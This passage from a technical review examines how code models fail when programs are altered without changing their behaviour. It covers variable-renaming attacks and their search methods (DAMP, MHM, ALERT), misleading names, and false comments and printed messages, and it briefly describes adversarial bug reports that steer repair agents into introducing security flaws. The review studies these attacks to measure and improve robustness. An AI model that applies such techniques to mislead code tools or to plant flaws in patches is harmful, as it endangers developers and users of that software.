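The search found local variable names that lowered the networks' F1, though by much less than a well-chosen print statement did. In a random test, renaming a variable would have appeared to have almost no effect on either network. With all eight transformations available, one step lowered F1 to 23.3 for seq2seq and 24.6 for code2seq, and five steps lowered it further. On another Java dataset, seq2seq fell from 32.3 to 9.8.

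These attacks chose names carefully but picked the place to change at random. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, optimized both. They write the altered program as

$$P'=(1-z)\cdot P+z\cdot u$$

Here $P$ is the original program as a list of tokens, each entry of $z$ is 1 if the attack changes that position and 0 otherwise, and $u$ holds the replacement tokens. The attack can change at most $k$ sites. Yes-or-no choices have no gradient, so the method temporarily allows values between 0 and 1, improves $z$ and $u$ by gradient steps, and then samples a definite choice. Alternating between updates to $z$ and $u$ worked better than updating them together. On Python and Java programs, Srikant and colleagues report about 1.5 times the success rate of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack, so the choice of site contributed.

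### Attacks that see only the model's answers

The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM) needs only a model's predictions and their confidence, not its weights, which most users don't have. It picks a variable, proposes replacement names at random, and decides whether to accept one. Metropolis-Hastings sampling is more likely to accept a change that brings the search closer to its goal, but it can also accept an unhelpful one, which keeps the search from getting stuck on the first promising name.

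MHM can choose very odd names. In one example from Yang and colleagues, it renames the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while their own attack, ALERT, renames it to `queue`. ALERT hides each occurrence of a variable, uses a pre-trained code model to generate 60 replacements, and keeps the 30 closest in meaning to the original name.

It then ranks the variables by importance. For each occurrence of a variable, it replaces the name with an "unknown" symbol and records how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. The variable's score is the sum of these drops. A greedy search starts with the highest-scoring variable, tries every substitute, and keeps the one that lowers confidence most before moving on to the next variable.

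The greedy search can miss renamings that work only in combination, so if it fails, a genetic search follows. The genetic search keeps a population of renaming plans, such as "`a` becomes `x`, `b` becomes `y`". It makes new plans by joining the start of one to the end of another or by changing a single name at random, and it keeps the plans that most reduce the model's confidence.

Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two pre-trained models that they fine-tuned separately for each task. They had MHM choose from the same natural-looking names as ALERT, so the comparison shows which search is better, but not how much using natural names reduces an attack's success.

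| Attack | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP, renaming | code2vec | Name a method | 94% success |
| DAMP, renaming | GGNN | Choose the right variable for a blank | 42% success |
| DAMP, renaming | GNN-FiLM | Choose the right variable for a blank | 16% success |
| Sketches, one step | seq2seq | Name a method | F1 falls from 37.8 to 23.3 |
| Optimized sites and tokens | seq2seq | Name a method | About 1.5 times the sketch attack's success rate |
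| MHM, natural names | CodeBERT / GraphCodeBERT | Detect a vulnerability | 36% / 55% success |
| MHM, natural names | CodeBERT / GraphCodeBERT | Detect equivalent code | 20% / 3% success |
| MHM, natural names | CodeBERT / GraphCodeBERT | Identify the author | 19% / 32% success |
| ALERT | CodeBERT / GraphCodeBERT | Detect a vulnerability | 54% / 77% success |
| ALERT | CodeBERT / GraphCodeBERT | Detect equivalent code | 28% / 8% success |
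| ALERT | CodeBERT / GraphCodeBERT | Identify the author | 36% / 61% success |

All of these results are old. They come from small, specialised models, most of which choose from a fixed set of answers, so none of the percentages is an estimate for a current large language model.

The attacks are harder to run on current models because commercial services usually keep the weights private, and many return text without a usable confidence score. Researchers can instead build the variants on a model whose weights are available and then test them on another. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) does this, using programs made with Srikant and colleagues' method on small sequence models. But a transferred variant is only a guess about the second model's weaknesses. Yefet and colleagues found little evidence that their variants transferred, even between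 GNN-FiLM and GGNN trained on the same data. If a transferred attack fails, the target may still be easy to fool with a search aimed at it directly.

### Choosing a test and reading its result

A random test estimates how much a model's accuracy typically falls when a given kind of program is altered in a given way. The estimate applies only to the kinds of programs and alterations that the sampling rule covers. For example, a test that renames variables to `var0` provides little evidence about how a model handles bad names that people actually write.

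A successful attack proves that a harmful variant exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on that variant, but a failed attack proves much less. GGNN stayed correct 96% of the time when the letters of a name were changed at random, but DAMP reduced that figure to 58% with the same number of tries. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports a newer attack with an average success rate 33% above ALERT's on the same two models and three tasks, and the review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) puts the newer attack's average at 84%. Every published success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a better search could achieve against that model, given the same freedom to change the program.

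Query budgets limit which attacks a tester can run. For a function with five variables that each occur once, ALERT's greedy stage can use 150 queries to try all the substitutes. Its genetic stage produces 64 new plans per round for up to 25 rounds, which can add 1,600 queries. That many queries takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a model that writes a page of reasoning before each answer. Yang and colleagues report that the greedy search alone used 83% fewer queries than MHM and still beat it on every task, so it is the sensible place to start. Anyone comparing two models should give both the same query budget.

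Adversarial attacks can succeed without rare or unnatural names. When Yefet and colleagues retrained code2vec with vocabularies of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 common names, DAMP still succeeded at least 93% of the time. ALERT also did well with names that four programmers rated close to 4 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with about 2 for MHM's original choices. Critics often object that nobody would write the names attacks find, and this objection has some force against a name like `scsqbhj`, which DAMP used to fool GGNN.

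Even a natural name can change the evidence available to the model. The renaming in ALERT's example is mildly misleading, because a queue is not quite the same thing as a buffer. Renaming is a more serious problem for authorship attribution, because variable names help identify who wrote the code. If a model predicts a different author after a renaming, its original prediction may have relied on good evidence that the attack removed. The authorship results are also uncertain by about nine points either way, because the test set has only 132 files.

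Starting only from correct answers excludes errors the model already made from an attack's success rate, but it still includes lucky guesses. CodeBERT was right about 64% of the time on the vulnerability task, which has two possible answers. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, about 57% of its correct answers would be lucky, and a search that could make it guess again for each variant would overturn nearly all of those. ALERT's success rate was 54%. This doesn't prove that CodeBERT was guessing, but a high success rate against a weak model need not reveal a separate weakness to names. Guessing explains far less of the result for equivalent code, where CodeBERT was 97% accurate and ALERT still succeeded 28% of the time. Readers can't make this comparison when a paper gives a success rate without the original accuracy.

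In most everyday uses, nobody is choosing variants to cause errors, so a random test is the better guide, provided its changes resemble those made to real code. Worst-of-*n* accuracy can still be useful. If a team runs a model on the same function after each of 20 refactorings, the chance of at least one wrong answer may matter more to them than its average accuracy.

An adversarial attack is the right test when someone gains from a wrong answer and can keep trying. Yefet and colleagues give the example of a developer who writes code to get an undeservedly high ranking from a search tool. The test should give the attacker only the access a real attacker would have. This developer can see the rankings and edit the code many times, but probably can't compute the tool's gradients. A search that uses only the rankings therefore gives a fairer estimate of the risk than DAMP, which uses gradients.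 The same search can supply examples for adversarial training, which is meant to make the model harder to fool.

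## Renaming variables and functions

Most of the attacks described so far changed names, but a successful attack doesn't show why the new name caused an error. The model may have needed information in the old name, or the new name may have misled it. The first problem matters for minified or decompiled code, where most of the original names are gone, and the second for code whose names are careless, out of date or deliberately false. A graded renaming test separates the two causes by giving a model the same programs under several sets of names, from helpful to misleading.

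### How to run a graded test

The tester decides which identifiers to rename and renames exactly those in every condition. For `sum_list`, the conditions might look like this:

| Condition | Function | Parameter | Variable | What a change from the row above indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `sum_list` | `numbers` | `total` | |
| Close synonyms | `add_values` | `nums` | `amount` | Sensitivity to wording |
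| Neutral placeholders | `func0` | `var0` | `var1` | Loss of a cue |
| Names from another program | `count_words` | `text` | `words` | Misdirection |

The third row is anonymous renaming and the fourth is misleading renaming. If $A$ is accuracy, the robustness drop under misleading names splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{misleading}}=(A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{neutral}})+(A_{\text{neutral}}-A_{\text{misleading}})$$

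The first bracket measures the loss of a cue, and the second roughly measures misdirection. The split is imperfect because names like `var0` are rare in ordinary code, and their rarity alone may cause errors. Names that clash with the code may also confuse a model without leading it toward a particular wrong answer. To establish misdirection, the tester has to check whether the wrong answers match what the misleading names suggest.

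### Face/Off on four tasks

Face/Off, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, uses all four conditions. Its synonyms are names that CodeBERT represents as similar to the originals, chosen without searching for harmful ones. For the misleading condition, Shen and colleagues replaced the original program's names with those of a randomly drawn program, the donor. They matched names by kind and order of appearance, so the donor's function name replaced the original function name, its first parameter replaced the first parameter, and so on. They did not require the donor to do something different from the original, so some of the "misleading" names may have been harmless.

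In code–description matching, a model predicts whether a description fits a function, and half of the pairs match. Code search again uses mean reciprocal rank. In summarization, the model writes one sentence, and ROUGE-L measures how many words it shares, in the same order, with the programmer's description. In completion, the model receives the start of a HumanEval function without the problem description and writes the rest, which must pass the tests.

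Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the four small models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B) and prompted the larger ones. Text-embedding-3 is an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors for search. All scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Model | Original | Synonyms | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.27 | 71.46 | 67.61 | 57.16 |
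| Matching | Llama 3 70B | 93.96 | 91.77 | 87.56 | 70.61 |
| Matching | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52 | 86.58 | 85.26 | 73.08 |
| Matching | GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 84.65 | 79.73 | 67.89 |
| Search | CodeBERT | 93.05 | 84.19 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
| Search | GraphCodeBERT | 93.98 | 86.78 | 79.81 | 45.82 |
| Search | Text-embedding-3 | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |
| Summarization | GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.75 | 14.08 | 14.97 | 12.76 |
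| Summarization | Llama 3 70B | 17.82 | 15.48 | 15.28 | 13.71 |
| Summarization | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.92 | 17.34 | 15.94 | 14.55 |
| Summarization | GPT-4o-mini | 17.81 | 15.33 | 14.44 | 13.73 |
| Summarization | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 22.22 | 15.88 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| Summarization | CodeBERT | 19.50 | 13.24 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| Summarization | CodeT5 | 22.64 | 16.98 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| Summarization | GraphCodeBERT | 20.06 | 15.87 | 12.98 | 9.66 |
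| Completion | GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.93 | 61.42 | 65.35 | 55.51 |
| Completion | Llama 3 70B | 62.20 | 52.28 | 58.26 | 40.94 |
| Completion | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 83.07 | 89.37 | 57.48 |
| Completion | GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 76.38 | 83.85 | 73.22 |

Misleading names gave the lowest score in every row. Other tables in the paper put GPT-3.5-turbo's matching score under neutral names at about 71.5, which is the synonym score here, so Shen and colleagues may have swapped the two entries. Warnings in the prompt and fine-tuning on renamed code narrowed the gaps but didn't close them.

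The matching scores understate the effect because half of each score comes from the false pairs, nearly all of which GPT-4o-mini rejected whatever the names. It accepted 77% of the true pairs with original names, 59% with neutral names and 39% with misleading ones.

The summarization scores are weaker evidence. When Shen and colleagues shuffled every token in the program, which destroys its meaning, GPT-3.5-turbo still scored 15.04 on ROUGE-L, about the same as on intact programs with neutral names. A summary can evidently get most of its ROUGE-L score by mentioning the right topic, so ROUGE-L is a poor measure of whether a model followed the code.

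In code completion, all four models did better with neutral placeholders than with synonyms, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did better with placeholders than with the original names. Its gain is small, since 3 points on HumanEval is about five problems at most. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that synonyms bring in new associations, while placeholders are at least consistent. Another possible explanation is that names chosen by similarity in CodeBERT are often not very good synonyms.

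Misleading names lowered the same four models' scores by 11 to 29 points. In one case, GPT-3.5-turbo correctly completed a function that computes mean absolute deviation when the names were neutral. With names taken from other code, such as `even_odd_count`, it wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference. The supplied fragment only computed an average, so the function's name was much of the evidence for what should come next, and it might have misled a programmer too.

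### The donor test

To test whether donor names steer a model toward the donor's meaning or only confuse it, Shen and colleagues gave each model a function and two descriptions, one of the function itself and one of the donor. If the names only confuse a model, there is no particular reason for it to choose the donor's description.

| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
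| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Neutral names barely changed the last three models' results, so these models could identify the right description from the code alone. With the donor's names, they chose the donor's description for 21% to 27% of the same functions. This is the clearest evidence in Face/Off that names can mislead models, because the code still contained the information they had used to answer correctly. Summaries written under misleading names also resembled the donor's description more than a random one, though less than the true one.

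Neutral names lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 8.5 points in the matching task but did not lower it in this test. The model could still pick the right description over a wrong one, so its matching score probably fell because it answered "yes" less often without a familiar word to confirm the match. A tester who used only the matching task might mistake this change for a failure to understand the code.

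### A control in which the code settles the answer

Descriptions, queries and unfinished functions all involve intent, and names are legitimate evidence of it. Shen and colleagues therefore added a type-inference task, where a model states whether a variable holds, say, a string, a number or a dictionary. They selected 317 variables from 217 Python projects, choosing variables whose types follow from nearby code, such as a line that sets the variable to an empty list. They removed type annotations and comments, then changed only the chosen variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a real name associated with a different type.

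| Names | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Neutral | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Accuracy changed by −3.2 to +2.2 points relative to the original names, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with misleading names than with neutral ones. These results considerably limit the main finding, because they show that these models don't always follow names when names and code conflict. Part of the large effect on the other tasks must come from names being useful there.

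The control also has weaknesses. It changes one name and leaves the rest of the program readable, while the main test changes nearly all the local names at once, so the smaller effect could be due to the smaller change as well as the different kind of task. The questions were also easy, and the models were already close to perfect on simple types such as numbers.

### What output prediction adds

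Output prediction is a more demanding control because the model has to follow several steps to reach the answer. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) compared output prediction with summarization on Python classes with descriptive names (ClassEval) and solutions to programming-contest problems (LiveCodeBench). They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and used GPT-4o to grade the summaries against reference descriptions.

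Renaming lowered the scores for summaries of whole classes from 86–88 to 59–77. GPT-4o, for example, recognised one class as a Minesweeper game from names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. After renaming, it described the code line by line as updates to a grid and never mentioned the game. On the contest code, three models lost 3 to 6 points and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly. Names in the contest code had a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval, so renaming removed little information.

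Renaming made the summary of the Minesweeper code less useful, although a line-by-line description of a grid can still be true. It removed real evidence about what the programmer was building. A drop in output prediction accuracy is a stronger sign that the model relies on a shortcut, because names don't affect the correct answer.

For this part, Le and colleagues kept only programs with many branches, which left 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They ran each program five times under four naming schemes. The averages over the four models are:

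| Names | ClassEval, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders, such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Terms from another field, such as `glucagon_d6` | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 81.1% | 87.2% |
| Look-alike strings of repeated characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |

Le and colleagues argue that familiar names prompt models to recall memorized answers. To test this, they gave the models new inputs and counted how often a prediction matched the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o predicted the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3.

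Memorization therefore explains some of the loss, but I doubt that it explains most of it. DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old answer on LiveCodeBench, yet look-alike names lowered its accuracy there from 99.3% to 91.8%. Nearly identical names make variables hard for anyone to keep apart, so trouble tracing such a program doesn't mean that a model is using a shortcut. On the contest code, misleading names lowered accuracy less than placeholders did, which is the reverse of the Face/Off result. Small differences in the ClassEval column mean little, since one program is worth 2.7 points.

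Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, more clearly separated the effect of removing informative names from the effect of adding misleading ones. They used 20 short functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript, and averaged scores over many prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason step by step, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative names and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B showed the same pattern, with 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. Uninformative names barely changed either model's score, while misleading names lowered scores by 10 to 12 points compared with uninformative ones. The other five models scored below 25% throughout, which is too low to show much.

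Misleading names lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 20 points in JavaScript but only 5 in Python. With ten programs per language, this gap may reflect the particular programs more than the languages. On a separate set of 50 programs, the new names furthest in meaning from the originals did not by themselves lower accuracy, so the difference in meaning is a poor predictor of how much a renaming lowers accuracy.

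Fifty computer science students had earlier attempted the same 20 functions under the same three conditions. They scored 40.5%, 38.7% and 38.0%, so names affected them less than they affected the two stronger models. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the originals, but the fifty students were divided into three groups, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

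### Evidence from newer models

Face/Off dates from September 2026, but its four general-purpose models date from 2024 and CodeBERT from 2020. There is less evidence on newer models, and it is mixed. When Spiess and colleagues renamed the variables in CRUXEval, GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.2% to 75.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only to 98.4%.

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on JavaScript with wrong names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. In readable code the model corrected the names, for instance by checking the signs in the formulas. He then obfuscated the program, which hid the names in an encoded table, and asked the model to restore it. The wrong names appeared in the restored code in all eight baseline runs and in all nine runs where the prompt told the model to check the names. When he asked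 for a fresh implementation instead, they appeared in only one run in five.

In 15 of the 17 runs that kept a wrong name, the model's comments described the operation correctly. The model had apparently identified what the code did but kept the name anyway, which may be the right choice if the user wants the author's original names back. A wrong name in the output therefore doesn't prove that a model misinterpreted the program. The case study covered only two programs, and Guzmán Lorenzo designed the tests and scored the comments himself.

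### Which names matter most

When Shen and colleagues replaced one identifier at a time, the average summarization score was 16.8 after a change to the function name, 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable. The function name had the largest effect, probably because programmers use it to summarize what the whole function does. Repetition doesn't explain the effect, since the function name appeared only 1.1 times per program on average, against 3.3 for a parameter.

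In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made separate datasets by replacing different kinds of names in code. They fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT separately on each dataset, then tested it on code search and on clone detection, which asks whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The results below are for Java code in which random strings replaced the names.

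| Names replaced | Code search, mean reciprocal rank | Clone detection, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 94.9 |
| Called functions | 69.8 | 94.7 |
| Variables | 67.7 | 92.6 |
| The function's own name | 60.9 | 94.0 |
| All three | 17.4 | 86.8 |

In code search, replacing each of the three kinds of name separately produces drops that add up to about 13 points, but replacing all three together lowers the score by 53. When one kind of name is missing, the others can largely make up for it, so a test that changes one kind at a time will underestimate how much a model depends on names. The drops are approximate because the scores for unaltered code come from an earlier paper.

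When Wang and colleagues replaced every name, real names shuffled between programs did almost the same damage as random strings (17.0 against 17.4). This seems inconsistent with Face/Off, where misleading names did far more damage than neutral ones, but training probably explains the difference. A network fine-tuned on shuffled names can learn to ignore them, so this experiment mainly measures how much information the original names held, rather than the effect of misleading names.

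Names of external functions are harder to test, because the snippet doesn't define them. Shen and colleagues added a line that gives each external function a new local name, then used the new name everywhere else. This lowered matching accuracy by 2 to 4 points compared with similar programs that had an equally long piece of dead code. The original name remained visible in the added line, so the full effect of renaming may be larger. Renaming a whole repository can stop a model from recognising a project from its training data, which makes any drop in performance harder to interpret.

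Which names matter most depends on the task. In clone detection, variable names mattered more than the function's own name. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, found that renaming local variables was the most harmful of eight transformations, cutting pass@10 by 50.5% to 57.3%. Renaming parameters had only a marginal effect. The harm from renaming local variables may be partly because a repair model has to write their names into its patch.

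Removing meaningful names sometimes improves precision. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) describes a test in which language models looked for implementations of known algorithms. Random names raised precision but lowered recall by 4 to 5 points, so the models missed more implementations. One possible reason for the higher precision is that the models could no longer mistake a method for bubble sort just because it was called `sort`.

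The effect of renaming also depends on the model. In *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs* (2025), obscuring variable names in students' programs lowered the score of a CodeBERT-based classifier by around 20% but did not significantly affect GPT-4o.

Renaming variables can have little effect even on a small, old network when the answer can be worked out from the rest of the code. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GraphCodeBERT fill in a hidden comparison operator in an `if` statement, then repeated the test with the two branches swapped, so that `!=` had to become `==`. GraphCodeBERT got both versions right for 65.2% of the programs with the original variable names and 64.6% with names like `var1`. In Face/Off's code search test, neutral names lowered the same network's score by 14 points.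 That test also renamed functions, which explains some of the difference. Names also matter more in search because they can match words in the query directly, whereas the choice between `==` and `!=` depends mainly on what the two branches do.

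## Misleading comments, docstrings and printed messages

Comments have even less to do with execution than names do, because Python discards them before it runs the code. A false comment can still change what a model predicts.

A model receives comments and code in the same token sequence. Comments are usually useful because programmers mostly write them to describe the code beside them, and a model trained on public code learns this association. Generating a function from its docstring depends on the association, but it can cause errors when a comment is false.

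### Where false text goes

A tester can put false text in a comment, a docstring or a print statement. Python stores a docstring with its function and displays the message from a print statement when the code runs. Adding a print statement is therefore not strictly semantics-preserving, but it is fair in output prediction, where the model predicts only the returned value.

The wording matters as much as the place. A tester might add any of these comments beside `return total` in `sum_list`, which returns 14 on `[3, 9, 2]`:

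| Comment | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Reviewed in March." | Distracts, without any claim about behaviour |
| "The input has no effect on the result." | Contradicts the code, but would fit almost any function |
| "The return value is 17." | Offers a specific wrong answer to this question |

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of contradiction on 17 language models, using the 800 CRUXEval questions and 479 from LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench questions concern 85 solutions that people had submitted to the programming site LeetCode. The baseline was each program after parsing and reprinting, which removed its comments and standardised its layout. After each change, CodeCrash ran the program on the question's input to confirm that the recorded answer was still correct.

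For the generic text, GPT-4o wrote false remarks about eight kinds of program element, including function headers, assignments, loops and return statements. The researchers kept the ones that were plainly wrong, such as a remark that a variable "is ignored during runtime" when the function returns it. One set of variants included these remarks as comments and another as printed messages. For the specific hints, GPT-4o replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and the tool added it as a comment. For example, it added "The return value is 3" to a program that returned 2.

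CodeCrash also has four structural changes for comparison: anonymous renaming, rewriting conditions in roundabout ways, adding dead code, and all three together. An earlier version of the paper, *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), gives the average robustness drop for each change, in percentage points. "Direct" means the model gave only an answer, and "step by step" means it wrote out the execution first. The paper reports step-by-step results for four of the changes.

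| Change | Direct, CRUXEval | Direct, LiveCodeBench | Direct, both | Step by step, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous renaming | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 | – |
| Rewritten conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | – |
| Dead code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 | – |
| All three structural changes | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| False printed messages | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
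| False hint about the answer | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 |

When models answered directly, false comments lowered accuracy about three times as much as removing every meaningful name did, and nearly as much as all the structural changes combined. Having the models write out their steps raised average accuracy on the unaltered programs from about 57% to 78% and eliminated more than half of the accuracy loss from false hints. It reduced the loss from the generic comments much less.

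For printed messages, the drop in accuracy grew from 13.3 to 14.6 points when models answered step by step. Lam and colleagues report that it shrank, from 23.6% to 19.6%, because they divide each drop by the accuracy on the unaltered programs, which was higher with step-by-step answers. Models still got more of these variants right when they wrote out the steps (about 63% against 44%). But a model that traces a program line by line also has to process each print statement, and it often copies the false message into its reasoning.

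The final paper's headline figures, an average drop of 23.2% with direct answers and 13.8% with step-by-step ones, come from the same division. In the earlier version, the figures are 23.2% and 13.7%, which correspond to drops of 13.1 and 10.1 percentage points. The combined structural change makes up half the weight of these averages, so they don't measure the effect of misleading text alone.

Averages also hide large differences between models. On LiveCodeBench with direct answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points to false comments and 32 to false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 and 13. The two models rank in opposite order on the two kinds of text, so testing only one kind would give the wrong ranking for the other. All 17 models are from around 2024, so the sizes of the drops may not hold for current ones. Most of the false text did not mislead the three reasoning models that Lam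 and colleagues also tested, although contradictory hints often doubled the length of their reasoning.

CodeCrash compares programs with false comments to programs with no comments, so the drop in accuracy combines the effect of falsehood with the effect of extra text. Lam and colleagues found that accuracy on CRUXEval fell further as they added more false comments, but either effect could produce that trend. A control with true comments of the same length, which CodeCrash lacks, would separate the two effects.

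### A correct trace and a wrong answer

In one CodeCrash example, Qwen2.5-72B had to predict the output of a function that returns a list of how often each character occurs in a string. The input, `"URW rNB"`, has seven different characters, including the space, so the function returns a list of seven ones. The variant contained six false messages, the last being that the return statement "outputs an empty list".

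The model went through the code in order and listed the printed messages. At the return statement, it repeated the last message as a reason the result would be an empty list. It then worked through the string character by character and correctly recorded a count of one for all seven, but still repeated the message's claim and answered `[]`.

This model could trace the program, so the error wasn't due to a lack of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar mistake on a function that measures the longest alternating stretch in a list. Its steps reached the correct value, 4, but it then answered 3, the number in a false hint. Without the hint, it went through the same steps and answered 4.

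The written reasoning doesn't always reveal the source of the error. GPT-4o followed another program correctly, then treated one of its operations as having no effect. A false comment made the same claim, but GPT-4o never mentioned it. A search of its reasoning for references to comments would have missed this. As with misleading names, a more reliable check is whether the answer suggested by the false text appears more often when that text is present. These three cases show that a model can override a correct trace, but they don't measure how often this happens.

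### False comments that raise the score

CodeCrash also includes input prediction, in which the model sees a function and an output and must supply an input that produces it. Under direct answering, the generic false comments raised average accuracy on this task by 2.2 points, and printed messages raised it by 0.3. False hints, which suggested a wrong input, lowered it by 12.6 points.

Lam and colleagues explain the gain with a function that applies a list of rules to a text. The rule `@` reverses the text, `~` capitalizes it, and any other character removes itself from the end of the text if present. GPT-4o had to find a text and rules that would produce `HI~`. On the clean version, it proposed the text `hi~` with the rules `~@`, which is wrong because the second rule turns `HI~` into `~IH`. With false comments added, GPT-4o noted that most operations supposedly had no effect and looked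 for rules that would trigger none of them. This works because the function then returns the text `HI~` unchanged.

The false comments pointed to an easy answer, a trivial but correct input that a programmer might well choose too. With such answers, the score no longer shows whether the model followed the program's logic, so a gain in input prediction is poor evidence of robustness. A tester could run each proposed input, record which branches execute, and separately report the inputs that skip most of the function.

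### When the comment may be right

Repair depends on intent, and a comment may be the best available record of it:

```python
def f(numbers):
    # Return the total of all the numbers.
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        total = total + numbers[i]
    return total
```

This function returns 12 on `[3, 9, 2]` because the loop stops one number early. A model that predicts an output of 14 has followed the comment and is wrong. A model asked to repair the function should probably follow the comment and correct the loop. If the comment read "Return the total, leaving out the last number", the same code would need no repair. Documentation falls between these two tasks, because a new summary has to be true of the code, but a writer who notices the conflict should report it rather than describe the bug as intended behavior.

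Researchers have known about this ambiguity since at least 2007, when Lin Tan and colleagues put the question "bugs or bad comments?" in the title of their paper on iComment. *DocPrism* (2025), a newer detector of such conflicts, cites that paper. A project's history sometimes resolves the ambiguity. *We Must Have Missed This Comment* (2026) covers Linux kernel comments that mention functions since renamed or removed. In these cases the comment is out of date and the code is fine. The paper's tool, ReCite, gives a language model the missing function's history so that it can name the successor or handle the removal.

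Sometimes a comment and its code disagree because the code is wrong. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) gives the example of a Java method whose comment describes emptying a queue and notifying nearby devices. The code empties the queue but never sends the notification. Nothing else in the method reveals the omission, so a model that ignored the comment would have no reason to add the missing line.

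Models seem to be worse at catching this second kind of conflict. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) tested seven models on Java methods and their Javadoc (documentation comments). Net detection gains were 55 to 77 points for faulty Javadoc but only 14 to 43 for faulty implementations. The gap may partly be because a false sentence is easier to spot than a single wrong operator. Even so, these models apparently tended to treat the code as correct, which is nearly the opposite of the CodeCrash result, so which source a model favours may depend a good deal on the task. In only one of the seven models did stated confidence separate the conflicts it caught from those it missed.

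The request that accompanies the code can also change a patch. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests three repair-agent pipelines and five models with adversarial bug reports, written to elicit patches that fix the reported bug but introduce a security flaw. The attack's success rate on correct patches reached up to 91%, while baseline attacks stayed below 20%. The attack alters the task description rather than the program, but it shows that misleading text can lead to a security flaw in a patch that still passes its functional tests.

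Generated tests may not catch such errors. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which examines models' internal activations, warns that stale comments and inconsistent docstrings can influence tests and reviews as well as repairs. If a model writes both a patch and its test from the same false comment, the wrong patch will pass.

A failing test written by a person avoids this problem. In the example above, a test that expects 14 on `[3, 9, 2]` supports the first comment and rules out the second. A model that still follows the second comment has made an error, whereas without the test it might only have made a reasonable guess. False comments also need their own experimental condition, because if they are combined with dead code or renaming, researchers can't tell which change altered the patch.

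### Telling a model to ignore comments

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore comments and other non-code elements. Lam and colleagues did this with three models, then repeated the LiveCodeBench questions. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Answers | No comments | False comments | False comments, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 67.8 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
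| DeepSeek-V3 | Step by step | 92.1 | 70.2 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 64.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 94.4 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Direct | 54.9 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Step by step | 90.4 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

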